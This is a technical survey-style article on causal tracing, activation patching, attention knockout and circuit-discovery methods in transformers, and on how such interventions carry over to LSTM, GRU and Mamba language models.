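# Causal tracing and circuit analysis in state-space and recurrent language models

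## Causal interventions in transformers and the structure they rely on

Causal tracing and circuit analysis are methods for finding which internal parts of a neural language model produce a given output. Both rely on interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the running model, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers developed them mainly on the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's methods as developed and tested "predominantly in transformer-based autoregressive language models".

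A transformer keeps a separate record for every token and can use any of these records at any later point. In state-space and recurrent language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent layer instead combines all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, which it updates at each token. Whether the interventions used on transformers are possible in these models, and whether their results mean the same thing, depends on which features of the transformer the interventions rely on.

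### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

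$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention module and $m$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Since layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all earlier contributions. (Real models also rescale the vector at each layer, a step that most analyses leave out of the notation.) The last token's vector after the last layer yields the logits, raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

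Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of the value vectors from the same positions. Across the whole sequence, the weights form a table with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source token. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs.

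The MLP is a two-layer network that transforms each token's vector independently of the others, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) illustrates the method with three runs. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", and the researcher stores every activation. In the corrupted run, Pelé replaces Michael Jordan in the prompt, and the answer changes to "soccer". In the patched run, the researcher reuses the Pelé prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the residual vector of the subject's last token after a middle layer, with the vector stored from the clean run. The model then computes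 everything downstream as usual. If "basketball" becomes likely again, the stored vector held information that matters to the answer.

The indirect effect puts a number on this. With $p$ standing for the probability of the clean answer in each run,

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose "basketball" has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.04 in the corrupted run and 0.42 in the patched run. Then IE = (0.42 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.5, so patching one vector restored half of the probability lost by changing the subject. A value of 0 means no restoration and 1 means full restoration. The ratio is negative if the patch makes the clean answer less likely than in the corrupted run.

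Causal tracing applies activation patching at each combination of layer and token position and records the indirect effect, producing a map of where a clean activation can restore the answer. A high value shows that the activation is enough to shift the output while the surrounding activations stay corrupted. The activation may still not be necessary, because other paths may carry the same information. Testing whether it is necessary requires removing it from a clean run.

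### What causal tracing found in GPT models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The corrupted run kept the text but added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The paper reports the unnormalised difference between patched and corrupted probability, so its percentages are on a different scale from the normalised values in later work.

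Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual vector, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues called the early to middle layers at this token the early site. They also found a late site in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. The early site was the new finding, since the late site is expected almost by construction because the model computes its prediction from the vector at that token a few layers later.

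Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token. They then restored a clean residual vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not cause this loss. The effect of restoring the lowest layers therefore appears to depend on the MLPs in the middle layers.

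"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesises from its causal tracing results that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the upper layers copies that output to the end of the prompt. The paper tests this further with rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP.

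It is now less clear how far this picture extends beyond GPT. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 transformers, using 100 facts that the model answered correctly. In GPT and LLaMA models, the effect was again concentrated in early MLPs. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into a Qwen base, early attention modules had the larger effect. Cutting the path through those attention modules, using Meng and colleagues' method, hardly reduced the recovery of the correct answer. Zeroing module outputs over five consecutive layers did reveal attention's contribution, so two interventions meant to measure the same thing disagreed in an ordinary transformer. Choe and colleagues conclude that the path-cutting test was too weak, but it may also be that early attention is sufficient to restore the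 answer in these models without being the only route to it.

### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to find when information moves between tokens, whereas causal tracing finds where it is located. Attention knockout stops one token from attending to another in chosen layers. Before a head turns its attention scores into weights, the researcher sets the score between receiving token $r$ and source token $c$ to minus infinity. The weight for that pair becomes zero, the other weights in the row rescale to sum to one, and the other rows don't change. The researcher then measures how much the answer's probability falls.

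Blocking attention in a single layer is rarely enough, because the information may already have moved in an earlier layer or may move in a later one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked windows of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and five at a time in the 28 layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They acknowledge that some information may still leak through. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle to upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the subject does.

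Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains by the time the last token draws on it. They projected the vector onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to almost 50%, well above other positions. They call this enrichment. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

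The last step is extraction. For 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, at least one attention module updated the last token with a vector whose top-scoring word was the model's final answer. When the subject was hidden from the last token, the figure fell to 30.2%. Attention did more than copy a finished answer, since the correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before extraction. In roughly a third of these cases (30.2% for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J), the weights of some attention head directly encoded the mapping from subject to attribute. This suggests that attention modules store some factual knowledge as well as transport it.

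### What to put in an activation's place

Ablation knocks out a component by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value from another prompt. The choice of replacement can determine the result.

Zero ablation is usually not neutral, because zero is an unusual value for a component to output. If a component adds a large, nearly constant vector to the residual stream on every prompt, later layers have adapted to it, and removing it disrupts them even if it carried no information about the task. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, which keeps the constant part but can still be a value the component never outputs. For example, if a component outputs +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, the mean is 0. Damage after either kind of ablation may show that the component mattered, or only that later layers received inputs unlike any in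 training. Some of the 88% drop in enrichment could come from such unfamiliar inputs, since the experiment zeroed ten MLPs at once.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from a run on a different prompt, so the new value is one that the model naturally produces. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it for this reason. Sharma and colleagues applied the same reasoning to corruption when they swapped one subject for another instead of adding noise. However, the test covers only what differs between the two prompts. Michael Jordan and Pelé are both athletes, so a component that encodes "athlete" will look irrelevant when one replaces the other. The combination of activations from two prompts also may not be natural, even though each activation is natural on its own.

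### Circuits and the edges between components

Circuit analysis examines how the important locations in a model work together, which a map of those locations does not show. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, typically attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges run from the output of one component to the input of a later one. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is enough to perform a given task. The graph's edges connect components across layers, whereas attention knockout cuts edges between tokens within a layer.

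The residual stream makes the graph possible. The input to any component is a sum of all earlier outputs, so each earlier component contributes a separate term, and a researcher can replace that one term and leave the others alone. Path patching uses this to test single routes. The version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small picks the indirect object of a sentence, works with a sender head and one or more receivers:

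1. Run the model on the original prompt, with the sender's output replaced by its value from another prompt and every other attention head frozen at its original value. MLPs recompute.
2. Record the input that the receivers would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receivers to the recorded values, and measure the output.

Freezing the other heads removes every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head.

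Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, its output is

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

where all four $x$'s are copies of the same input, one for each path through the network. To test whether the path through both layers matters, the researcher feeds a different prompt into $x_3$ alone. A hypothesis names the paths that matter, the test scrambles all the others, and the change in output shows how much the hypothesis left out.

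Their example was induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The standard account needs two heads: one records which token came before each token, and a later one finds where the current token last appeared and copies what followed. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the paths named by that account explained 28.2% of the effect of the induction heads. Adding paths that pass through other heads without moving between tokens raised the figure to 48.6%, so an account of a circuit can be right in outline and still miss about half of the computation, even in a very small model.

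ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates the slow work of testing routes by hand. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one by one, substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, and compares the resulting prediction with the full model's using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any sensible ending is greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

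ACDC is sensitive to its settings. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched with zeros but did badly with corrupted activations, even though researchers generally prefer this kind of resampling. It also runs a forward pass for each edge it tests, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

Edge attribution patching replaces these passes with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge $e$ by

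$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $L$ measures task performance, $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the edge's activations on the two prompts, and the gradient of $L$ is taken at the clean activation. The score is the dot product of this gradient and the change in activation from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. If an edge carries (1.0, 0.2) on the clean prompt and (0.4, 0.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (2, −1), the score is −0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = −1.5. Two forward passes give all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

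The ranking matched hand-built circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but the estimated scores approximated real patching poorly. On the one task where Syed et al. compared the two directly, the scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects and overstated them by about a factor of two. Syed et al. suggest running the fast method first, then ACDC on what remains. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later refinement that integrates gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

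### Four assumptions to test

Barez and colleagues write that work on transformers has not addressed how recurrent states store information or how to trace causal effects across their updates. They also cite several techniques that researchers have adapted to Mamba and RWKV with varying success. Sharma and colleagues report that patching along specific attention paths is harder to adapt to Mamba than plain activation patching. The difficulty arises because the methods above rely on four properties of transformers.

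In a transformer, each activation vector belongs to a single token. The vector at the subject's last token may contain information from earlier words, but it can be overwritten without overwriting the vectors of other tokens. A claim such as "the fact is recalled at the subject's last token" depends on this. A recurrent state mixes contributions from all earlier tokens, so replacing it replaces all of them together.

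Attention knockout requires a separate attention entry for each pair of tokens, so that a researcher can block one token's influence on another. In transformers, the block is exact within one layer, but information can leak across layers and make the result less clear. In a recurrence, a token's influence on a later token passes through every update between them.

One assumption is that transformers move and store information in separate modules. Under this assumption, a high effect in the MLPs counts as evidence of storage, and a high effect in attention counts as evidence of transport. This is the weakest of the four assumptions even in transformers, given the factual mappings that Geva and colleagues found in attention heads and the early attention effects in Qwen.

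Path patching and ACDC need nodes, and a transformer's architecture supplies natural ones, such as attention heads, though the computation may not be divided along the same lines. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied transformers in which each MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. In a Qwen3 model, restoring one expert had about half the effect of restoring the whole block. In Mixtral, restoring the selected expert had less effect than restoring the other active expert in the same layer, and the effect came from the two together. Mamba has neither attention heads nor MLPs, so anyone who wants to draw a circuit in it must first decide what the nodes are.

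## Interventions on LSTMs and GRUs before and alongside Mamba

Researchers changed activations inside recurrent language models several years before Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, credits activation patching, which it calls interchange intervention, to two papers from 2020. Even before 2020, researchers ran experiments that fixed or removed parts of a recurrent network's state. Most of these used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard architecture for text at the time.

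In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on its value classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used every unit. When they fixed this unit at 1 or −1 during generation, the model produced positive or negative reviews, respectively, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

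In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) zeroed neurons in LSTM translation models. They ranked a model's 500 neurons by how strongly each correlated with neurons in separately trained models. Zeroing the top 50 in an English–Spanish model lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

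### The LSTM's cell state and gates

An LSTM layer reads one token at a time and keeps two vectors. The cell state $c_t$ is its longer-term memory, and the hidden state $h_t$ is what it passes to the next layer and to its own next step:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication of matching coordinates. The forget gate $f_t$, input gate $i_t$ and output gate $o_t$ have values between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content that can be added to the cell. A unit keeps its old value if its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0, and replaces it with the new content if the two are reversed. The layer computes each gate from the current token $x_t$ and the previous hidden state, for example $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

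These two vectors, one pair per layer, hold everything the model retains from earlier tokens. Replacing all of them with vectors from another prompt would make the model continue exactly as if it had read that prompt, but would not show where in the state a piece of information is. Researchers therefore have to choose which part of the state to change.

### Correcting the state with a diagnostic classifier

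In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) chose directions in the state that predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They used a pretrained LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, and counted its prediction as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then trained diagnostic classifiers, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, on the cell state, hidden state and gates of both layers.

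The second layer's cell state was the most informative. Classifiers trained on it predicted the verb's number with 91% accuracy in sentences the language model got right and 65% in sentences it got wrong. Classifiers trained at the subject transferred poorly to later words, while those trained on the words between subject and verb transferred well to one another. The network seems to re-encode number soon after the subject and then keep it in a fairly stable form. In the sentences the model got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any distracting noun appeared.

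This is where Giulianelli and colleagues intervened. They paused the model after the subject, applied classifiers to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and measured the error $E$ between the predicted number and the correct one. They then moved each state a small step in the direction that reduced the error,

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5,$$

with the same step for $c$, and let the model read the rest of the sentence as usual. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had originally scored "suggests" at −5.75 and "suggest" at −5.70, a slight preference for the wrong form. After the correction the scores were −5.69 and −6.44.

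Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense variants made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. The test set has only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain amounts to three sentences. The second gain, about 18 sentences out of 369, is better evidence. The change also persisted at later words, where classifiers on the gates became more accurate even though the intervention had not changed the gates directly.

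The correction used the right answer for each sentence, so it is a causal test and not a way to repair the model. It raised accuracy, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to do, and this suggests that the directions the classifiers found influence the verb. They can't be the whole explanation, because the model still got nearly a quarter of the nonsense sentences wrong after the correction.

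### Two units that carry number over long distances

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for individual units in the same language model. They zeroed each of its 1,300 units in turn and tested agreement on sentences built from templates, with 600 sentences per condition.

Zeroing either of two units had an unusually large effect. In sentences like "the boys near the car greet", zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", zeroing unit 988 reduced it from 87.2% to 54.2%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. When the verb directly followed the subject, neither ablation reduced accuracy by as much as 10%.

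When a singular subject appears, the singular unit's forget gate closes, clearing the old value, and its input gate opens, storing the new one. The gates then reverse, which protects the stored value from later nouns. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. The singular unit stores a value only for singular subjects, so its normal value on plural ones is probably close to zero. That makes zero ablation less artificial here than it often is.

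Lakretz and colleagues also looked for units that control the gates. They trained a regression to predict how many phrases are open at each word of a sentence, and examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, became more active between subject and verb, then dropped sharply after the verb. Its connections to the number units' forget gates were strongly positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean), and those to their input gates were strongly negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). When unit 1150 is active, these connections push both number units to keep their stored values.

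These three units look much like a circuit, and they were found three years before *Interpretability in the Wild* described one in GPT-2 Small. The evidence for the connections is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Zeroing the syntax-related units as a group reduced accuracy on the harder sentences, but Lakretz and colleagues inferred the route from unit 1150 to the number units from its weights. They did not cut that route and measure the result.

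The search also missed ten other units in the second layer that encode the number of the most recent noun. Although none of them had stood out when zeroed alone, zeroing them together damaged agreement in easy sentences more than zeroing random groups of the same size.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

A unit and a direction are both linear parts of the state: a researcher can read or replace them without knowing what the rest contains. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a recurrent network that doesn't store its memory this way. They used the GRU (gated recurrent unit), which has a single state vector to intervene on:

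$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the update gate and $u_t$ the new content. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, each output became the next input. Models with between 48 and 1,024 units repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the GRU's state. They tested this with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state so that groups of coordinates line up with positions. They ran the GRU on two sequences, copied the coordinates for some positions from the first final state into the second, and checked whether the GRU then produced the second sequence with the first sequence's tokens at those positions. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring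 tokens, but neither approach worked in the smallest models.

| Intervention accuracy by state size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap a subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The update gates suggested another explanation. In the 1,024-unit model, different groups of units stopped accepting input at different positions, which gives each position its own subspace. In the 64-unit model, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A toy model that Csordás and colleagues built shows how this can store a sequence. Each token is scaled by 0.4 relative to the previous one, so after "a b c" the state is

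$$h = e_a + 0.4\,e_b + 0.16\,e_c,$$

where $e_a$, $e_b$ and $e_c$ are the tokens' vectors. The largest term is $e_a$, so the model outputs "a". It then receives "a" as its next input and subtracts $e_a$, which leaves $e_b$ as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the model reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

Patching a linear subspace can't isolate a position in such a state. After "a b a", the state is $1.16\,e_a + 0.4\,e_b$, and replacing the component along $e_a$ changes the first and third positions together. Changing only the second token from "b" to "d" requires adding $0.4\,(e_d - e_b)$, which depends on the position, the old token and the new one.

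The third intervention in the table does this. It adds the difference between two token vectors, multiplied by a scale that depends on position $j$:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b.$$

Csordás and colleagues learned the token vectors $E$ and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ from data. In the 64-unit model, the edit using these parameters worked 87% of the time. When they fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, accuracy fell to 21%. The edit inserts learned vectors, whereas ordinary activation patching copies activations from a second run.

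The subspace search can succeed in 64-unit networks, so small size alone does not explain its failure in the original models. When GRUs were trained without receiving their own outputs while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible, swapping pair subspaces worked 95% of the time at 64 units. Ordinary probes also failed on the original 64-unit models. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the final state 1% of the time and a two-layer network 4%, while a newly trained GRU that received its own outputs recovered it 98% of the time. A researcher relying on the standard tools could have concluded that the state did not contain the sequence.

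A successful edit alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The magnitude edit worked 94% of the time in the largest model, where every position also has its own subspace. The case for a magnitude code in the small models therefore also depends on the subspace swaps failing in those models.

It is unclear how often such codes occur in trained language models. This one suits reading items back in order but not looking them up in an arbitrary order, and only in the two smallest sizes was no other solution found. Csordás and colleagues expect similar codes in LSTMs and think that transformers and state-space models could learn them too, but they tested neither prediction. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used causal interventions to find number variables in subspaces of recurrent networks, so linear methods work on some recurrent states. Still,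 *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the GRU result among several counterexamples to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction.

### Modular addition and redundant frequencies

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found a more orderly state in a simple recurrent network with 256 units and no gates. The network learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it learned to solve the rest.

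The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, it encodes $a$ as $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping:

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b).$$

The network relied on six of 56 possible frequencies, which is what "sparse in Fourier terms" means. Each frequency needs a sine and a cosine, and the matrix that turns the final state into an answer needed only 12 directions to keep accuracy at 100%. The matrix that carries the state from one step to the next needed 32. When Rangamani kept only the remaining directions, accuracy fell to chance (0.885%). Earlier work had found the same method of addition in a one-layer transformer, so two quite different architectures can learn the same algorithm.

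Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output matrix. Removing any single one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively had no effect for the first two, then reduced accuracy to 87.3%, 28.3%, 6.2% and finally chance. A search that zeroes one component at a time, like that of Lakretz and colleagues, would have found nothing important here, because the other frequencies can still produce the answer. The ablation was cleanest at the output, because most directions in the other matrices mixed several frequencies, so removing one weakened others too. The experiment is therefore better evidence for what the final state contains than for how the recurrent update computes it.

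### Why the state does not split by token

None of these interventions removes one token's influence on a later one, as attention knockout does in a transformer. At first sight an LSTM seems to allow it. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, unrolled the cell-state equation into a sum with one term per token:

$$c_T = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot i_k \odot \tilde{c}_k.$$

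Each term is the content written at token $k$, reduced by every later forget gate. But the gates and the new content all depend on the previous hidden state, and therefore on earlier tokens. Deleting the term for "boys" would leave in place any effect the word had on the gates in other terms, whereas removing the word from the prompt would change those gates too.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tried to separate these effects by dividing each gate's value among its inputs. Because the functions inside the gates are nonlinear, an input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. For example, if the inputs to a tanh are 2 and −1, the output is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the 2 contributes 0.96 if it is added first but 1.52 if it is added second. Murdoch and colleagues average over the possible orders, which gives 1.24, but another rule would give a different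 number. Contributions from different gates are then multiplied together, and the analyst must decide which products to attribute to the word being studied. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) makes that choice an explicit setting of the method, and *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) notes that the result can only approximate a word's effect.

The same problem affects GRUs, whose gates and new content also depend on the previous state. Training can still produce a state that behaves almost like a sum over tokens, as it did in Csordás and colleagues' smallest models, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. In Mamba, the update is linear in the state and the gates don't depend on that state, so within a layer the state can be split exactly into one term per position.

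## What a Mamba layer computes and where it can be patched

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a language model whose gates, unlike an LSTM's, depend only on the current input. Such gates let training handle all positions of a text in parallel, as *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out. These gates also let a researcher write out what each position contributed to the recurrent state, although the state holds only the total.

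### The steps inside one layer

Between layers, Mamba keeps one residual vector per token, as a transformer does, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Papers on Mamba often use $h$ both for this vector and for the recurrent state. Here $r_t$ is the residual vector of token $t$, and $h_t$ is the recurrent state after token $t$. A layer does the following at each token:

1. **Input projections.** It normalises $r_t$ and multiplies the result by two matrices. This gives a vector $a_t$ for the main branch and a vector $z_t$ for the gate branch, each usually twice as long as $r_t$. Every coordinate of $a_t$ is a channel.
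2. **Convolution.** Each channel replaces its value with a weighted sum of its values at the current token and the three tokens before it.
3. **SiLU.** A smooth function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(v) = v\,\sigma(v)$, leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The result is $x_t$, the input to the recurrence.
4. **Selective recurrence.** Each channel updates its part of the state and reads an output $y_t$ from it.
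5. **Gate.** The layer multiplies $y_t$ by $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)$, coordinate by coordinate.
6. **Output projection.** A last matrix turns the product into the layer's output $o_t$, which the layer adds to $r_t$.

Published descriptions differ on where the normalisation goes. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) puts it after the addition in the last step. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which studies a released model with 370 million parameters, puts it at the layer's input. The difference matters for circuit analysis because path patching relies on the residual stream being the plain sum of layer outputs, which is true only in the second arrangement.

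The recurrence in the fourth step is, for a single channel,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

and the channel's output at that token is then

$$y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

The channel's input $x_t$ is one number, and its state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers. $A_t$ sets how much of each number carries over to the next step, $B_t$ determines how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ determines what the layer reads out of the state. The term $D x_t$ passes the input to the output without going through the state. Because $A_t$ is diagonal, each of the $N$ numbers updates independently of the others. A layer with 2,048 channels and 16 numbers per channel has a state of 32,768 numbers, regardless of how many tokens it has processed.

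The layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input, using all channels together:

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w_\Delta \cdot x_t + b_\Delta), \quad A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \quad B_t = \Delta_t W_B x_t, \quad C_t = W_C x_t.$$

In these formulas $x_t$ stands for the whole vector of channel inputs. Each channel has its own step size. The softplus function keeps $\Delta_t$ positive, and the learned parameter $A$ is negative and the same for every token, so each entry of $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A small step size keeps the old state and mostly ignores the current token, while a large one clears the state and writes the token in. (Gu and Dao's original formula for $B_t$ is slightly more complicated. Ali and colleagues and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso both give the product used here.)

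In the simplest case, with one number per channel, $A = -1$ and a constant write weight of 1, Gu and Dao show that their original formula reduces to

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)).$$

This has the same form as the GRU's update, except that both the gate and the new content depend only on the current input.

Gu and Dao merged the transformer's attention and MLP modules into one Mamba block, and two of these blocks have about as many parameters as one attention module and one MLP. Because Mamba has no separate MLP, a researcher can't compare a module that moves information with one that only transforms it. The closest comparison is between the main branch and the gate branch, whose outputs are multiplied together before anything reaches the residual stream.

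Within a layer, information can pass from one token to later ones through the convolution, which carries it up to three tokens forward, or through the recurrent state, which carries it any distance. The state is the main difference from a transformer, because it carries information alongside the residual stream and is not tied to any single token.

### The implicit attention matrix

Although the state mixes tokens, the recurrence is simple enough to write out as a sum. Starting from an empty state,

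$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= B_1x_1,\\
h_2 &= A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2,\\
h_3 &= A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.
\end{aligned}$$

Each update multiplies everything already in the state by the new $A_t$ and adds one term. Reading the state at token $q$ multiplies it by $C_q$, so, leaving aside the direct term $Dx_q$,

$$y_q = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \alpha_{q,k}\,x_k, \qquad \alpha_{q,k} = C_q\,(A_q A_{q-1}\cdots A_{k+1})\,B_k.$$

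Ali and colleagues arrange the weights $\alpha_{q,k}$ in a table with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source token, like an attention table. This is the implicit attention matrix. For three tokens it is

$$\begin{bmatrix} C_1B_1 & 0 & 0 \\ C_2A_2B_1 & C_2B_2 & 0 \\ C_3A_3A_2B_1 & C_3A_3B_2 & C_3B_3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

$C_q$ acts as a query and $B_k$ as a key. There is no softmax, so the weights in a row need not sum to one and can be negative. Each channel has its own attention matrix, whereas a transformer has one per head. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba models contain about a thousand times as many of these matrices as transformers do. A single attention map for a Mamba layer is therefore an average over many channels that may behave differently.

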